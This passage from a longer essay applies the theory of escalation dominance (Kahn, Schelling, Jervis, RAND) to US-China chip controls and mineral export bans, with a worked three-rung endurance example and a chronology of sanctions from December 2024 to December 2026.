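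Miles, a former adviser on nuclear deterrence in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, shows why the looser version is not enough. If Russia expected to lose a conventional war with the United States, it would have a reason to move to limited nuclear use, where it might do better. An advantage at some levels of conflict can therefore cause the escalation it was meant to prevent. To remove that incentive, a side must have the advantage at every higher level its opponent could move to.

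A state's threats to escalate are powerful only to the extent that its opponent recognises its escalation dominance, according to *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force. If two states each think they have escalation dominance, at least one is wrong, and neither has a reason to stop escalating.

RAND's example of a state that did recognise its position is Serbia during NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. The Serbian government waited for its air defences, NATO's bombing errors or foreign help to weaken the alliance's will, and gave in after all three had failed to do so. RAND warns that calling this escalation dominance does not explain it, because anyone who knows enough about a conflict to apply the label correctly already knows everything the label could tell them.

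### Superiority, resolve and risk

A country can have more power overall without having escalation dominance. Kahn remarked that in almost every colonial conflict after the Second World War, the colonial power had the physical means to suppress the uprising indefinitely. France still left Algeria. A country whose economy is several times the size of its opponent's may be in a similar position if the opponent can withhold something the larger economy needs and the larger economy has no effective reply. Total output or trade doesn't show which side would do better at a particular rung.

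Resolve, the willingness to bear losses for what is at stake, matters a great deal, but having more of it is not the same as escalation dominance. Fitzsimmons (2017), in *The False Allure of Escalation Dominance*, gives the example of a war over Taiwan. Chinese leaders might think their regime's survival depended on winning, while the United States would be defending more abstract interests such as stability and its own credibility. China might then hold out even at a level of escalation where American forces had the upper hand. But a state can't win by resolve alone if it has run out of ways to hurt an opponent that can still hurt it.

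Writers disagree about whether escalation dominance includes resolve. Fitzsimmons treats it mainly as superior capability, which an opponent with greater resolve may defeat. In the RAND study's broader usage, weaker enemies have sometimes achieved escalation dominance over American forces because the United States had little at stake and was unwilling to take casualties. Derasat's *Why escalation dominance is not formal game theory but is still useful* also treats dominance broadly, as a matter of which side is better placed to endure, control or benefit from each stage of a conflict. The broad sense suits a trade conflict better, because the side that loses less money may still give in first.

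The economist Thomas Schelling described a contest that a state could win without any advantage in force. In a "competition in risk-taking", each side raises the danger of a disaster that neither wants and neither fully controls, such as a general nuclear war that starts by accident. The side more willing to run this risk wins, because the other gives way first. RAND's researchers make a related criticism of the ladder image, that nobody can fall up a ladder. They compare escalation instead to crossing the face of a ravine, where a climber may slip at any step.

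A small calculation shows why force need not matter. Suppose that giving way would cost a side *C* and the disaster would cost it *D*. If it expects the other side to back down unless the disaster happens first, it should hold out as long as the probability of disaster is below

*C* / *D*.

If a state would lose 1 unit by giving way and 50 in a disaster, it will accept a risk of disaster of up to 2 per cent. If its opponent would lose 5 by giving way and the same 50 in a disaster, the opponent will accept up to 10 per cent. A crisis with a 5 per cent chance of disaster therefore favours the opponent, even if its army is half the size.

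Dominance and risk-taking can operate in the same crisis. Kahn wrote that escalation typically involves a competition in risk-taking or resolve as well as a matching of local resources. He thought fear of the other side's reaction usually deters a state from escalating more than the drawbacks of the step itself do.

### Whether an advantage matters when both sides suffer

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, raised the main objection to escalation dominance. In the early 1980s, American strategy was to be able to meet and block Soviet forces at any level of fighting. In *The Madness beyond MAD*, Jervis (1984) argued that this strategy relied on reasoning from before nuclear weapons. An army once had to defeat its enemy before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so an army that was winning protected its own country. With nuclear weapons, the losing side can still destroy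 the other's cities. If one side would lose 40 million people at some level of fighting and the other 60 million, the first has a clear advantage at that level. But its leaders would be as anxious as their opponents to avoid reaching it, so the advantage does not decide who backs down.

Jervis took the point further than Schelling, who had allowed that military superiority might help a state in a competition in risk-taking. Jervis replied that Schelling gave no argument for this, and he cited another passage of Schelling's as evidence against it. If a clash between a squad and a division can start an unintended war, Schelling had written, "their potencies are equal in respect of the threats that count". Preble and Ruiz (2026) defend Jervis's argument in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, where they set out to refute recent calls for the United States to seek nuclear superiority.

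One reply is that the objection holds only near the top of the ladder. When both sides can survive their losses, a government has reason to care whether it would lose more or less than its opponent. Kahn's case for dominance also rested on protecting allies. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, but a promise to accept its own destruction for someone else's sake is hard to believe. He therefore thought American forces had to be strong enough that the Soviet Union would always prefer conciliation.

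Another reply cites what states have done. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) reviews four books whose authors doubt that nuclear weapons changed international politics as much as Jervis believed, and find that nuclear states still face strong pressures to compete. The reviewer answers that these pressures are weaker for some states than for others, and that the books confirm that fear of unintended escalation restrains states that can destroy each other. In any case, competition for an advantage shows only that governments believe it is worth having, not that it would decide a crisis.

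Stephen Peter Rosen had argued that military advantage was vital in determining each side's resolve in Vietnam. Jervis answered that the war was a long and costly struggle over an objective that was relatively minor for the United States. His answer leaves the objection intact where nuclear war is the danger, but it seems to concede that advantage may matter in long contests over limited stakes. Trade conflicts are usually of this kind. Losing half a year's supply of magnets would be expensive, but it would not destroy a country, and its government could compare that loss with the other side's.

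Jervis's objection still partly applies. If two states cut off everything they could, the damage to both might be so great that neither cared much which had suffered more. A government that expected this would regard the most severe economic measures as unusable, however much more they would hurt its rival.

### From nuclear weapons to trade

*Dangerous Thresholds* mentions that states escalate in trade disputes, and it says many of its points apply beyond military conflict. But it studies only cases that involved force or might come to involve it, and economic pressure differs from force in ways that affect who holds an advantage.

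Economic losses build up over months, while a nuclear exchange could do most of its damage within hours. A government short of magnets can decide each week whether to carry on, so the outcome depends on endurance, meaning how long a side will bear the losses at a given rung before it concedes. Slow damage can also make it hard to tell when a side has moved up a rung. According to RAND, the American campaign against Japanese merchant shipping in the Second World War grew from almost nothing until it had destroyed Japan's economy, although no single step fundamentally changed the terms of the war. An export ministry could escalate in the same gradual way by approving slightly fewer licences each month.

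Private firms bear these losses before governments do. When Ford closed a plant for lack of magnets, its workers and shareholders lost money, and the loss put pressure on the US government only to the extent that they could make it a political problem. Two countries with the same loss of output may therefore differ greatly in how long they can hold out, depending on who loses and how much influence those people have through lobbying or voting. Firms also act in their own interest by stockpiling, asking for exemptions, moving production abroad and sometimes smuggling. A car maker, for example, may prefer to move its motor factory to the country that has the magnets, and its government has less control over that decision than over its armed forces.

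Governments can reverse most economic measures. A ministry can restore a suspended licence in a day, which makes escalation easier both to start and to stop. Reversibility also weakens Schelling's competition in risk-taking, because a shortage seldom causes a sudden, irreversible disaster. The exception would be a trade conflict that might set off a financial panic or a war.

Both sides must still act to end a trade conflict. Kahn observed that one aggressive party can start a quarrel, but it usually takes two to make an agreement. Each side may wait for the other to lift its restrictions first, and losses continue while they wait.

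A cut-off also gives its target a reason to find substitutes, as the United States did with masks and China is trying to do with chips. Unlike a missile arsenal, which stays dangerous after an enemy has seen one missile fired, a supplier that withholds its product may have fewer dependent customers the next time. The loss of trust can outlast the restriction, so lifting it does not restore the supplier's earlier leverage.

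A state whose leverage declines with use or with time may be tempted to use it early. Fitzsimmons makes a similar point about military crises, in which the weaker side may take greater risks if it sees a short-lived chance to escalate successfully. A state that expected its customers to have new magnet suppliers in three years could reason the same way.

The two sides may also disagree about what counts as a new rung. According to the RAND study, NATO planners used cruise missiles against an air-defence target in Bosnia in 1995 for purely practical reasons, but Serbian leaders saw a major escalation. Similarly, an official may add some subsidiaries to a blacklist to close a loophole and consider it routine enforcement, while the other government may see deliberate escalation and respond in kind.

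### An illustrative example with three rungs

The following example is an original illustration. Its numbers come from no source and do not measure any real country. A chip state and a mineral state are in dispute, and each has a stake of 12, meaning that winning is worth 12 units of loss to it. Its endurance in months is

endurance = stake / monthly loss.

At rung 1 the chip state stops selling chips. At rung 2 the mineral state also stops selling magnets. At rung 3 the chip state also cuts off chip-making equipment and design software.

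| Rung | Chip state's monthly loss | Mineral state's monthly loss | Chip state's endurance | Mineral state's endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: chips cut | 1 | 2 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 2: magnets also cut | 4 | 2 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 3: equipment and software also cut | 4 | 6 | 3 months | 2 months |

The advantage shifts twice as the contest escalates. If the contest stayed at rung 1, the mineral state would concede first, so it has a reason to cut off magnets. At rung 2 the chip state would concede first, so it has a reason to move to rung 3, where the mineral state gives in after two months. If both states foresee this, the mineral state concedes at rung 1, because withholding magnets would only lead to a more damaging defeat. The state with the advantage at the last usable rung therefore prevails, even if neither state escalates that far.

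The chip state wins without having escalation dominance in the strict sense, because it would do worse at rung 2, the next rung its opponent could move to. It has only what Kahn first described, a marked advantage on one stretch of the ladder, in this case the top. Its position is fragile because the result could change if its leaders were unwilling to use rung 3, or if the mineral state found a fourth measure that hurt the chip state badly.

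Delay could also change the outcome, because losses at one rung reduce what a side can bear at the next. Suppose the mineral state cuts off magnets at once and the chip state waits *t* months before moving to rung 3. By then the chip state will have lost 4*t* and the mineral state 2*t*. The chip state could last another (12 − 4*t*)/4 months and the mineral state another (12 − 2*t*)/6, which are equal when *t* is 1.5. If the chip state waits longer than six weeks, it loses a contest it would have won by responding promptly.

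Now suppose that the chip state faces an election, and its government feels every loss twice as strongly. At rung 3 its monthly loss rises to 8 and its endurance falls to 1.5 months, while the mineral state can still last two, so the advantage there passes to the mineral state. The mineral state also leads at rung 2, where it can last six months and the chip state one and a half. If both sides know this, the mineral state has escalation dominance in the strict sense, although neither country's factories, mines or laboratories have changed. Halving the chip state's stake would have had the same effect as doubling its losses. A 50 per cent increase in its losses would have produced a tie at rung 3.

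The arithmetic also depends on monthly losses staying constant, but substitution would reduce them. If the mineral state's loss at rung 1 fell by 5 per cent a month as it found other chips, it would last about seven months instead of six. If the loss fell by 20 per cent a month, the total could never exceed 2/0.2, or 10. That is less than the state's stake of 12, so it could hold out indefinitely. Few industries can replace advanced chips that quickly, but a country that had prepared substitutes might come close.

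Real governments are much less certain than those in the example. If each side could estimate endurance only to within a month, the chip state might last from two to four months at rung 3, and the mineral state from one to three. Both could then reasonably expect to win, and both might escalate. A state may also use uncertainty to deter. Miles distinguishes dominance from "flexible response", a strategy in which a state tries only to keep its opponent from being confident of winning. A mineral state with no hope of dominating could still use this strategy to make the chip state hesitate.

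Bluffing is also missing. A mineral state that expected to last two months would have a strong incentive to claim that it could last four, and to keep the size of its chip stocks secret. The chip state could test the claim only by going to rung 3 and losing 4 a month. A state can show more convincingly that its endurance has grown by building large public stockpiles or subsidizing the firms that a cut-off would hurt most, since both measures do lengthen it.

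Outside parties could decide the contest. The most advanced lithography machines are Dutch, so the chip state might need an ally's agreement to use all of rung 3. If the ally refused, and the remaining equipment and software controls did too little harm, rung 2 would become the last usable rung. The mineral state would then win, because it could hold out for six months and the chip state for only three. Other countries might sell the mineral state older equipment or pass magnets on to the chip state, and those with car industries would press both sides to settle.

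## Sanction and counter-sanction, December 2024 to December 2026

In the three-rung example, each state knew its own losses and its rival's. The United States and China have had to learn theirs by imposing sanctions on each other. The four rounds since December 2024 give some evidence of which cut-offs hurt, how fast, and which measures each government later withdrew. This evidence bears only indirectly on governed chips, because Washington acted to slow China's chip industry, change the terms of trade and close loopholes, and did not punish anyone for tampering in any of the four rounds.

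A withdrawn sanction is also hard to interpret. A government may lift one because the other side's retaliation hurts, because the sanction is hurting its own companies, or because it wants a successful summit.

### December 2024: chip equipment against minor metals

On 2 December 2024 the US Commerce Department restricted more kinds of chip-making equipment and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and blacklisted 140 Chinese chip companies. In the main rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security also claimed authority over some foreign equipment made with American technology. A less noticed clause covers software keys, the codes that unlock a program or machine. An exporter needs the same permission for a key as for the product it unlocks, even if the key only renews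 an existing licence. The operating licences proposed for governed chips would work much like these keys, so American law may already treat renewing one as an export the government can refuse.

China responded the next day. Its commerce ministry banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, tightened its reviews of graphite shipments, and barred exports of all dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users. It also prohibited companies in other countries from passing the banned materials on to American buyers. Thomson Reuters had not seen this type of clause in earlier Chinese export rules.

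According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025), neither side had previously answered the other's controls within a day. The speed probably reflects preparation more than resolve. China had required licences for gallium and germanium since 2023 and for antimony since September 2024, and its officials had used the applications to learn who bought what. The regulations that allowed them to act against re-exports had taken effect two days before the ban.

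The best estimate of the potential harm predates the ban. Nassar, Shojaeddini and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying potential effects of China's gallium and germanium export restrictions on the U.S. economy*, calculated that losing all of China's net exports of the two metals would cost the United States $3.4 billion in GDP, or about 0.01 per cent of American output, with a range of $1.7 billion to $9 billion. *Beyond Rare Earths*, a study of gallium by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an official estimate of $8 billion for that metal alone. This seems to be the top of Nassar and colleagues' range for gallium, since their central figure for it is $3.1 billion.

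Even the smaller loss did not occur, because the metals kept arriving. *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China's export ban* (2025), a Reuters investigation published by BNN Bloomberg, found that American imports of all three metals were on course to match or exceed their earlier levels. Thailand and Mexico mine very little antimony and have one smelter each, yet they sent the United States 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides between December and April. One Thai subsidiary of a Chinese producer shipped about 27 times as much as a year earlier. An American dealer said he was getting about 200 kilograms of gallium a month out of China in packages labelled as iron, zinc or art supplies. He wanted 500 but feared that larger shipments would attract attention.

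According to CSIS, gallium reached $687 a kilogram in Rotterdam in May 2025, over 150 per cent above its price before the controls. The United States officially uses about 20 tonnes a year, so at that price the extra cost would be around $8 million. CSIS thinks real consumption, including gallium inside imported components, may be as high as 200 tonnes, which would raise the extra cost to about $80 million. Neither estimate includes the cost of disruption. Henkel, a German maker of industrial adhesives, had to suspend deliveries because it was short of antimony. CSIS expected the shortage to worsen as companies used up their stocks and a Chinese campaign against smuggling, which began that May, took effect.

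Neither government gave way. The Biden administration issued further chip controls in January 2025, and China kept its ban for eleven months. The Trump administration dropped the January controls, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, but Business Recorder's *China slams US ‘bullying’ over new warnings on Huawei chips* attributes this to complaints from other countries the rule would have shut out. The ban's small effect is better explained by China's failure to stop the metals leaking out than by the United States being able to do without them, since buyers who pay more than double for smuggled gallium evidently need it. If so, the small effect reflects weak Chinese enforcement in the ban's first months, and a tighter ban could do much more damage.

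### April 2025: rare earths against tariffs, then software against rare earths

China imposed its next mineral controls in response to new American tariffs rather than chip sanctions, restricting exports of tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, indium and some molybdenum products on 4 February 2025. Carnegie's paper, published ten days later, called rare-earth magnets "the sum of this fear" because no supply chain outside China could replace Chinese supply. On 2 April President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world, and two days later China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Luck and Gray recount in *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions* that China also raised its own tariffs, which reached 125 per cent, and blacklisted more American companies.

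Exports to every country needed a licence, and officials took weeks to issue one. China's magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford's plant closure came in these weeks, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift hatchback in Japan. Within two months, the licensing requirement had done more visible damage than the outright ban on minor metals did in its first six months. This was partly because a magnet made to fit one motor is harder to relabel and reroute than a packet of metal, and because car makers keep small stocks. The licensing rule also covered every country, so a trader in Thailand had no unrestricted supply to divert.

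In Geneva on 12 May the two governments suspended most of the tariffs they had added since April. American officials believed that China had also agreed to release the magnets, and they accused it of stalling when shipments stayed low. Within days of the meeting, the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could breach American export controls and lead to fines or prison. The Chinese commerce ministry called the warning bullying and threatened to use Chinese law against anyone who helped enforce it.

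In late May, about eight weeks after the magnet controls began, the United States told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens to stop selling chip-design software to Chinese customers. It also restricted exports of jet-engine parts and ethane, a gas that Chinese plastics factories buy mostly from the United States. Negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June and agreed that China would speed up magnet licences and the United States would lift its latest restrictions. The software companies could sell to Chinese customers again from early July. In mid-July the United States also agreed to license Nvidia's H20, a weaker AI chip made for the Chinese market. It had blocked the chip in April, which cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments.

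The concessions on both sides did not restore the earlier situation. The United States had removed the software restrictions entirely, but China had only approved more licences. It kept the licensing system, so it could slow shipments again without announcing anything.

It is uncertain how much China gained by restricting magnet exports. The tariff cuts agreed in Geneva have another obvious explanation, because American tariffs of 145 per cent had nearly stopped trade with China and alarmed financial markets before any car plant closed. The H20 decision is more closely tied to magnets, since Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said publicly that the administration had made it part of the magnet deal. But Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the sales, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the controls had only spurred Chinese competitors. In August the administration asked for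 15 per cent of the revenue, which suggests that it saw commercial advantages too.

The software cut-off is equally hard to judge. It lasted about five weeks, too short for most Chinese designers' licences to expire, and it coincided with the other restrictions and a telephone call between Trump and Xi Jinping. China may have released magnets because it feared a long software ban, or it may have obtained what it wanted from the London meeting in return for processing paperwork that it could later slow down.

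### September 2025: the affiliates rule and the Busan truce

On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by blacklisted companies. American officials said this "affiliates rule" closed a loophole, since a listed firm could previously buy through a subsidiary with another name. The rule immediately restricted thousands more Chinese companies, and Beijing saw it as breaking the calm that had followed the summer's concessions.

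China replied ten days later, on 9 October, with controls far wider than any it had tried before. It added five more rare earths to its control list and claimed the right to license foreign products in which controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value, with case-by-case reviews for uses in advanced chips. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* notes that the package also covered some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. Trump responded the next day by threatening an additional 100 per cent tariff and controls on "critical software" from 1 November.

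Hardly any of this took effect. Most of the Chinese controls were due to start in November and December, so estimates of the harm from this round were forecasts, such as the IEA's upper estimate of $6.5 trillion in exposed production. On 30 October Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to the truce. China suspended the October controls for a year, and in November suspended the mineral ban of December 2024. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year and halved a 20 per cent tariff it had tied to the fentanyl trade.

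This round offers the clearest evidence that minerals can restrain American technology policy. Washington issued an export control, China threatened to withhold minerals, and Washington shelved the control within six weeks. Yet the administration also wanted things the affiliates rule could not deliver, including soybean sales and a summit, and had little at stake in a rule barely a month old. China made a concession too, shelving controls that might have driven foreign manufacturers to find other suppliers. It won relief from only the newest American measure, while the older and more important equipment and memory controls of December 2024 stayed in place throughout.

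Minerals trade also remained restricted under the truce. General licensing requirements and the ban on supplying American military users stayed in force, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

### Nexperia and the test of legacy chips

The affiliates rule had an immediate consequence for Nexperia, a company based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, that makes simple chips to control lights, airbags and windows in cars. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was among the firms that Washington had blacklisted in December 2024, so the rule would have restricted Nexperia too. On 30 September, one day after the rule appeared, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, saying it feared that the company's technology and production would move to China. A week later, an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief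 executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to win an exemption.

Within four days of the Dutch order, China banned exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packages about 70 per cent of the company's chips. Car makers had no approved replacement. Honda stopped a factory in Mexico in late October and cut output in the United States and Canada. In November it told investors that it would lose about 110,000 vehicles and 150 billion yen (roughly $1 billion) in operating profit because of the shortage. Volkswagen and several German suppliers also warned of stoppages.

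After Busan, China began to exempt civilian shipments, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order, giving up formal control of Nexperia. But the court kept Zhang out of his post, and the company had split. In late October its Dutch management had stopped sending silicon wafers to the Dongguan plant, which relied on Nexperia's European factories for much of its supply. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into the company's management and left Zhang suspended, and the Dutch and Chinese sides of the company had still not reconciled.

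The export ban hurt car makers within a month. But Honda, a Japanese company with no part in the dispute, had the best-documented loss. China could hurt the Dutch government only indirectly, through pressure from other countries' car makers, and it risked leaving its own plant without wafers. The episode also offers little evidence that China could repeat the effect across legacy chips generally, because it never tried a ban that broad.

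### November 2026: the remote-access rule

The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. On 23 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an extension to 10 January 2027 and said both sides wanted to see whether they could reach a larger deal, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). China announced its part of the extension on 9 November. By then, American officials had complained repeatedly that magnets were arriving too slowly. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* describes the tacit bargain behind the truce, in which China would let critical minerals flow and Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions.

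Washington imposed a new chip control on 16 November, one week after China's announcement. Earlier controls covered shipments of AI chips, so a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). It also applies to companies from Russia, Iran and other restricted countries.

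TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A TPP of 12 million is therefore equivalent to roughly 750 H100s, the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives a smaller figure, about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, because each of these newer chips has a higher TPP.

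The rule adds up capacity across data centres that share workloads, according to The National Law Review. A Chinese company could apparently still rent several hundred chips in each of several unconnected places, which would help it more with serving customers than with training a very large model. The rule also covers chips already installed, if the data centre later puts them to a restricted use. Exporters must warn their customers of this and keep records of who the data centre's own customers are. Existing centres that serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future purchases. Washington has thus extended its authority over a chip's use long past the sale, although the chip has no function that reports how it is used.

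The same document requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments. The potential harm to China is large. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. How much of this computing power China loses will depend on enforcement, and two weeks later no measurement of the loss was available. In the first market reaction, shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6 per cent at their lowest, while those of SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 9 per cent on hopes of more domestic orders.

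Beijing's foreign ministry replied the next day that the rule violated the two sides' understanding and promised "necessary measures". The commerce ministry warned of countermeasures if Washington went ahead. But on 24 November, one day after Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies, the commerce ministry extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to 27 January 2027. The suspension had been due to lapse on 27 November. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* points out that Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting it expire.

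The delay in restricting Megaspeed may show how fear of Chinese retaliation affects American decisions. When reporters asked why the Commerce Department had taken so long, Trump suggested that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Trump may have been excusing Lutnick in a quarrel with the Treasury. But if he was right, China's counter-leverage delayed action against a private firm suspected of diverting chips, a much smaller step than punishing the Chinese state for tampering.

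Events in Washington partly explain the timing of the rule. Huang had resigned from Nvidia the week before, after admitting to an affair with a businesswoman. American officials reportedly believed Chinese intelligence had recruited her, a claim China rejects. Rush Doshi, who handled China policy in the Biden White House, said the scandal had driven the rule. If so, the administration may have issued it without first deciding that the United States could win a fight over minerals.

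### Why China held back

China may have held back because it expected to lose. It still wants American chips, and Washington could tighten the rule further or raise tariffs. Trump claimed in November that the United States would have all the rare earths it needed within ten months, though that is very little time to open new mines and refineries. But China's mineral controls had helped to force an American retreat only a year earlier, and its hold on gallium had not weakened since. China also protested loudly, which a government that felt weak might not have done.

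Patience is another possibility. Xi faces a Communist Party congress in 2027, at which he is likely to seek a fourth term, and he is already occupied with investigations of senior officials. He was also due to meet Trump again at the G20 summit in Florida in December. Trump had pressed Nvidia to bring Huang back, which Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called "a huge victory" for the Chinese because Huang favours selling them chips. Wilder thought Beijing had probably planned the extension before Huang's return but announced it early as a message to Trump. Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines ordered 50 Boeing jets.

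Chinese researchers close to the government stress a third motive, that Beijing is waiting to see what the rule does. Zhou Mi, who works at a commerce ministry institute, said different American agencies have "different practices" and that China's response would depend on how much its companies suffered. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining the option to escalate again. These statements are weak evidence on their own, because an official who feared a confrontation would also have reason to describe the delay as a choice.

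The timing of Beijing's response may help to tell these motives apart. The National Law Review expected the rule to take effect on 19 November, so the 90 days for existing data centres would end around 17 February 2027. The truce expires on 10 January and the mineral suspension on 27 January, before it is clear how many licences Washington will refuse. If Beijing is waiting to see how strictly the rule is enforced, it should want another short extension and then base its response on the refusals. If the congress matters most to Beijing, it should stay quiet for most of 2027 even if enforcement is strict. If Beijing is holding back out of weakness, its behaviour would look the same as patience until after the congress, so this motive is the hardest of the three to confirm.

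China may also be showing less restraint than its announcements suggest. *US-China-Handelsfrieden*, an article on a German investors' website, cites trade-journal figures showing that China exported a record 41,892 tonnes of magnets from January to August 2026 but sent only 9.6 per cent of them to the United States, the lowest share in the series. Slow licensing could explain the low share, and would amount to gradual pressure under cover of the truce. But American defence companies must stop using Chinese magnets from January 2027, and many may have switched suppliers early. The figures are second-hand and cannot establish the cause.

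### Robots and new tariffs

A day after the extension, on 25 November, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and warned that it could double the rate if talks collapsed. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* describes the planned tariff as consistent with the earlier agreement. On 30 November China said it would require export licences for advanced legged robots, their joints and related software from 29 December. Hours later three American departments and agencies warned companies that China was trying to stop them from moving supply chains elsewhere.

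Whether the robot controls are retaliation is disputed. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* calls them tit-for-tat and mentions American restrictions on foreign robots from July. China took four months to respond if it was answering those restrictions, or two weeks if it was answering the remote-access rule. The commerce ministry denies that the controls are retaliation. In Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), it cites military uses such as reconnaissance and says it gave other governments advance notice. The technical thresholds, which include a speed of 20 kilometres an hour and a range of 15 kilometres according to Rediff's *China Imposes Export Controls On Walking Robots* (2026), partly fit that account.

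If Beijing did mean the controls as a retaliatory sanction, they would do the United States very little harm. Chinese firms shipped 97 per cent of the world's humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, but most buyers are researchers, who can wait, and the sellers need their business. Unitree, a leading producer, earns over 40 per cent of its revenue abroad, and its shares fell by 8 per cent, according to The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology*.

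On 1 December the Chinese commerce ministry again criticized the limits on remote computing, along with more than 20 measures the American telecoms regulator had taken since the Busan meeting. It announced no new countermeasure against the chip rule.

### Separating tariffs from chip controls

Several of these exchanges mixed tariffs with technology controls, so it is easy to credit China's mineral controls with defeating chip sanctions when the controls were aimed at something else. The table groups the main Chinese responses by the American measure that came just before each one.

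| American measure | Type | Chinese reply | Delay | What Washington later withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and memory rule, December 2024 | Chip control | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | 1 day | Nothing |
| Tariffs, February 2025 | Tariff | Controls on tungsten and four other metals | Same day as the tariffs began | Nothing before Busan |
| "Reciprocal" tariffs, April 2025 | Tariff | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets | 2 days | Most of the added tariffs, in May |
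| Affiliates rule, September 2025 | Export control | Wide rare-earth controls | 10 days | The rule, for a year |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Chip control | None clearly linked by 2 December | – | Nothing by 2 December |

The best-documented harm from mineral controls, the car-plant closures of spring 2025, came after China restricted exports in response to US tariffs. Chip policy became involved only later, when Washington restricted software to get China to resume magnet shipments and then allowed sales of the H20. The closures therefore don't show that China would impose the same losses over every chip rule. It responded to the December 2024 rule by restricting metals that mattered much less, and for at least two weeks it responded to the November 2026 rule only with statements.

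Tariffs also make it harder to tell who gave way. They raise prices for the country that imposes them, so a president has reasons to cut them whatever the other side does. Most chip controls put their direct costs on a few companies, which makes them easier to keep. That may be why Washington abandoned most of the April tariffs within six weeks but has kept the core chip controls for years. The affiliates rule is the main exception among the technology measures, and in that case a larger threat coincided with a tariff bargain.

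For nine days, no new tariff accompanied the remote-access rule, which made it close to a clean test of how China responds to chip controls. That ended when the 20 per cent tariff was announced on 25 November. If China lets the mineral suspension lapse on 27 January, it could be responding to the chip rule or the tariff, and Beijing will have little reason to say which.

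## Who holds escalation dominance: the arguments and their premises

Some commentators argue that the United States has escalation dominance over China, others that China has it, and others that neither does. These arguments contradict each other less than they seem to, because some are about tariffs and others are about export controls, and few specify how long a contest they assume.

### Bessent, Posen and the tariff war

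Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the American case on CNBC in April 2025. He said China had made a "big mistake" by retaliating against US tariffs because it was "playing with a pair of twos". According to Quartz, he reasoned that the United States sold China only a fifth of what China sold to it.

Besides relying on that ratio, the argument assumes that lost sales hurt a seller more than lost supplies hurt a buyer, that Chinese exporters can't find other customers, and that both governments use only tariffs. If all this were true, Washington could always tax more trade than Beijing could, and China would do worse at every higher level of escalation.

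Events contradicted each assumption within weeks. China matched the American rate at 34, 84 and 125 per cent, according to Baldwin's *When Trump Met Escalation Dominance* (2026). Rates that high stop most trade, so the country with more imports left to tax gains nothing by raising them again. Arrivals at the port of Los Angeles dropped sharply in early May, and large retailers warned of shortages. Chinese exporters found other buyers. Their sales to the United States fell by 20 per cent in 2025, yet China had a record trade surplus of $1.2 trillion, according to Bunzel's book review in Al Majalla, *There's no need to fear China's economy* (2026). Beijing had also gone beyond tariffs by requiring licences for magnet exports.

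Adam Posen, president of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, wrote that "it is China that has escalation dominance in this trade war" in an essay he later discussed on the Foreign Affairs podcast. China Daily's *Trade wars to cost US dearly, warns Peterson Institute researcher* (2025) dates the essay to 9 April, a month before the Geneva talks. Posen's main premise was that a country with a trade deficit depends on the goods it buys, so China could escalate beyond tariffs by withholding products from smartphones to medicines. Writing on Econlib, the economist Scott Sumner supported the same view with the textbook argument that most of the gains from trade go to the importer, although the public tends to think they go to the exporter.

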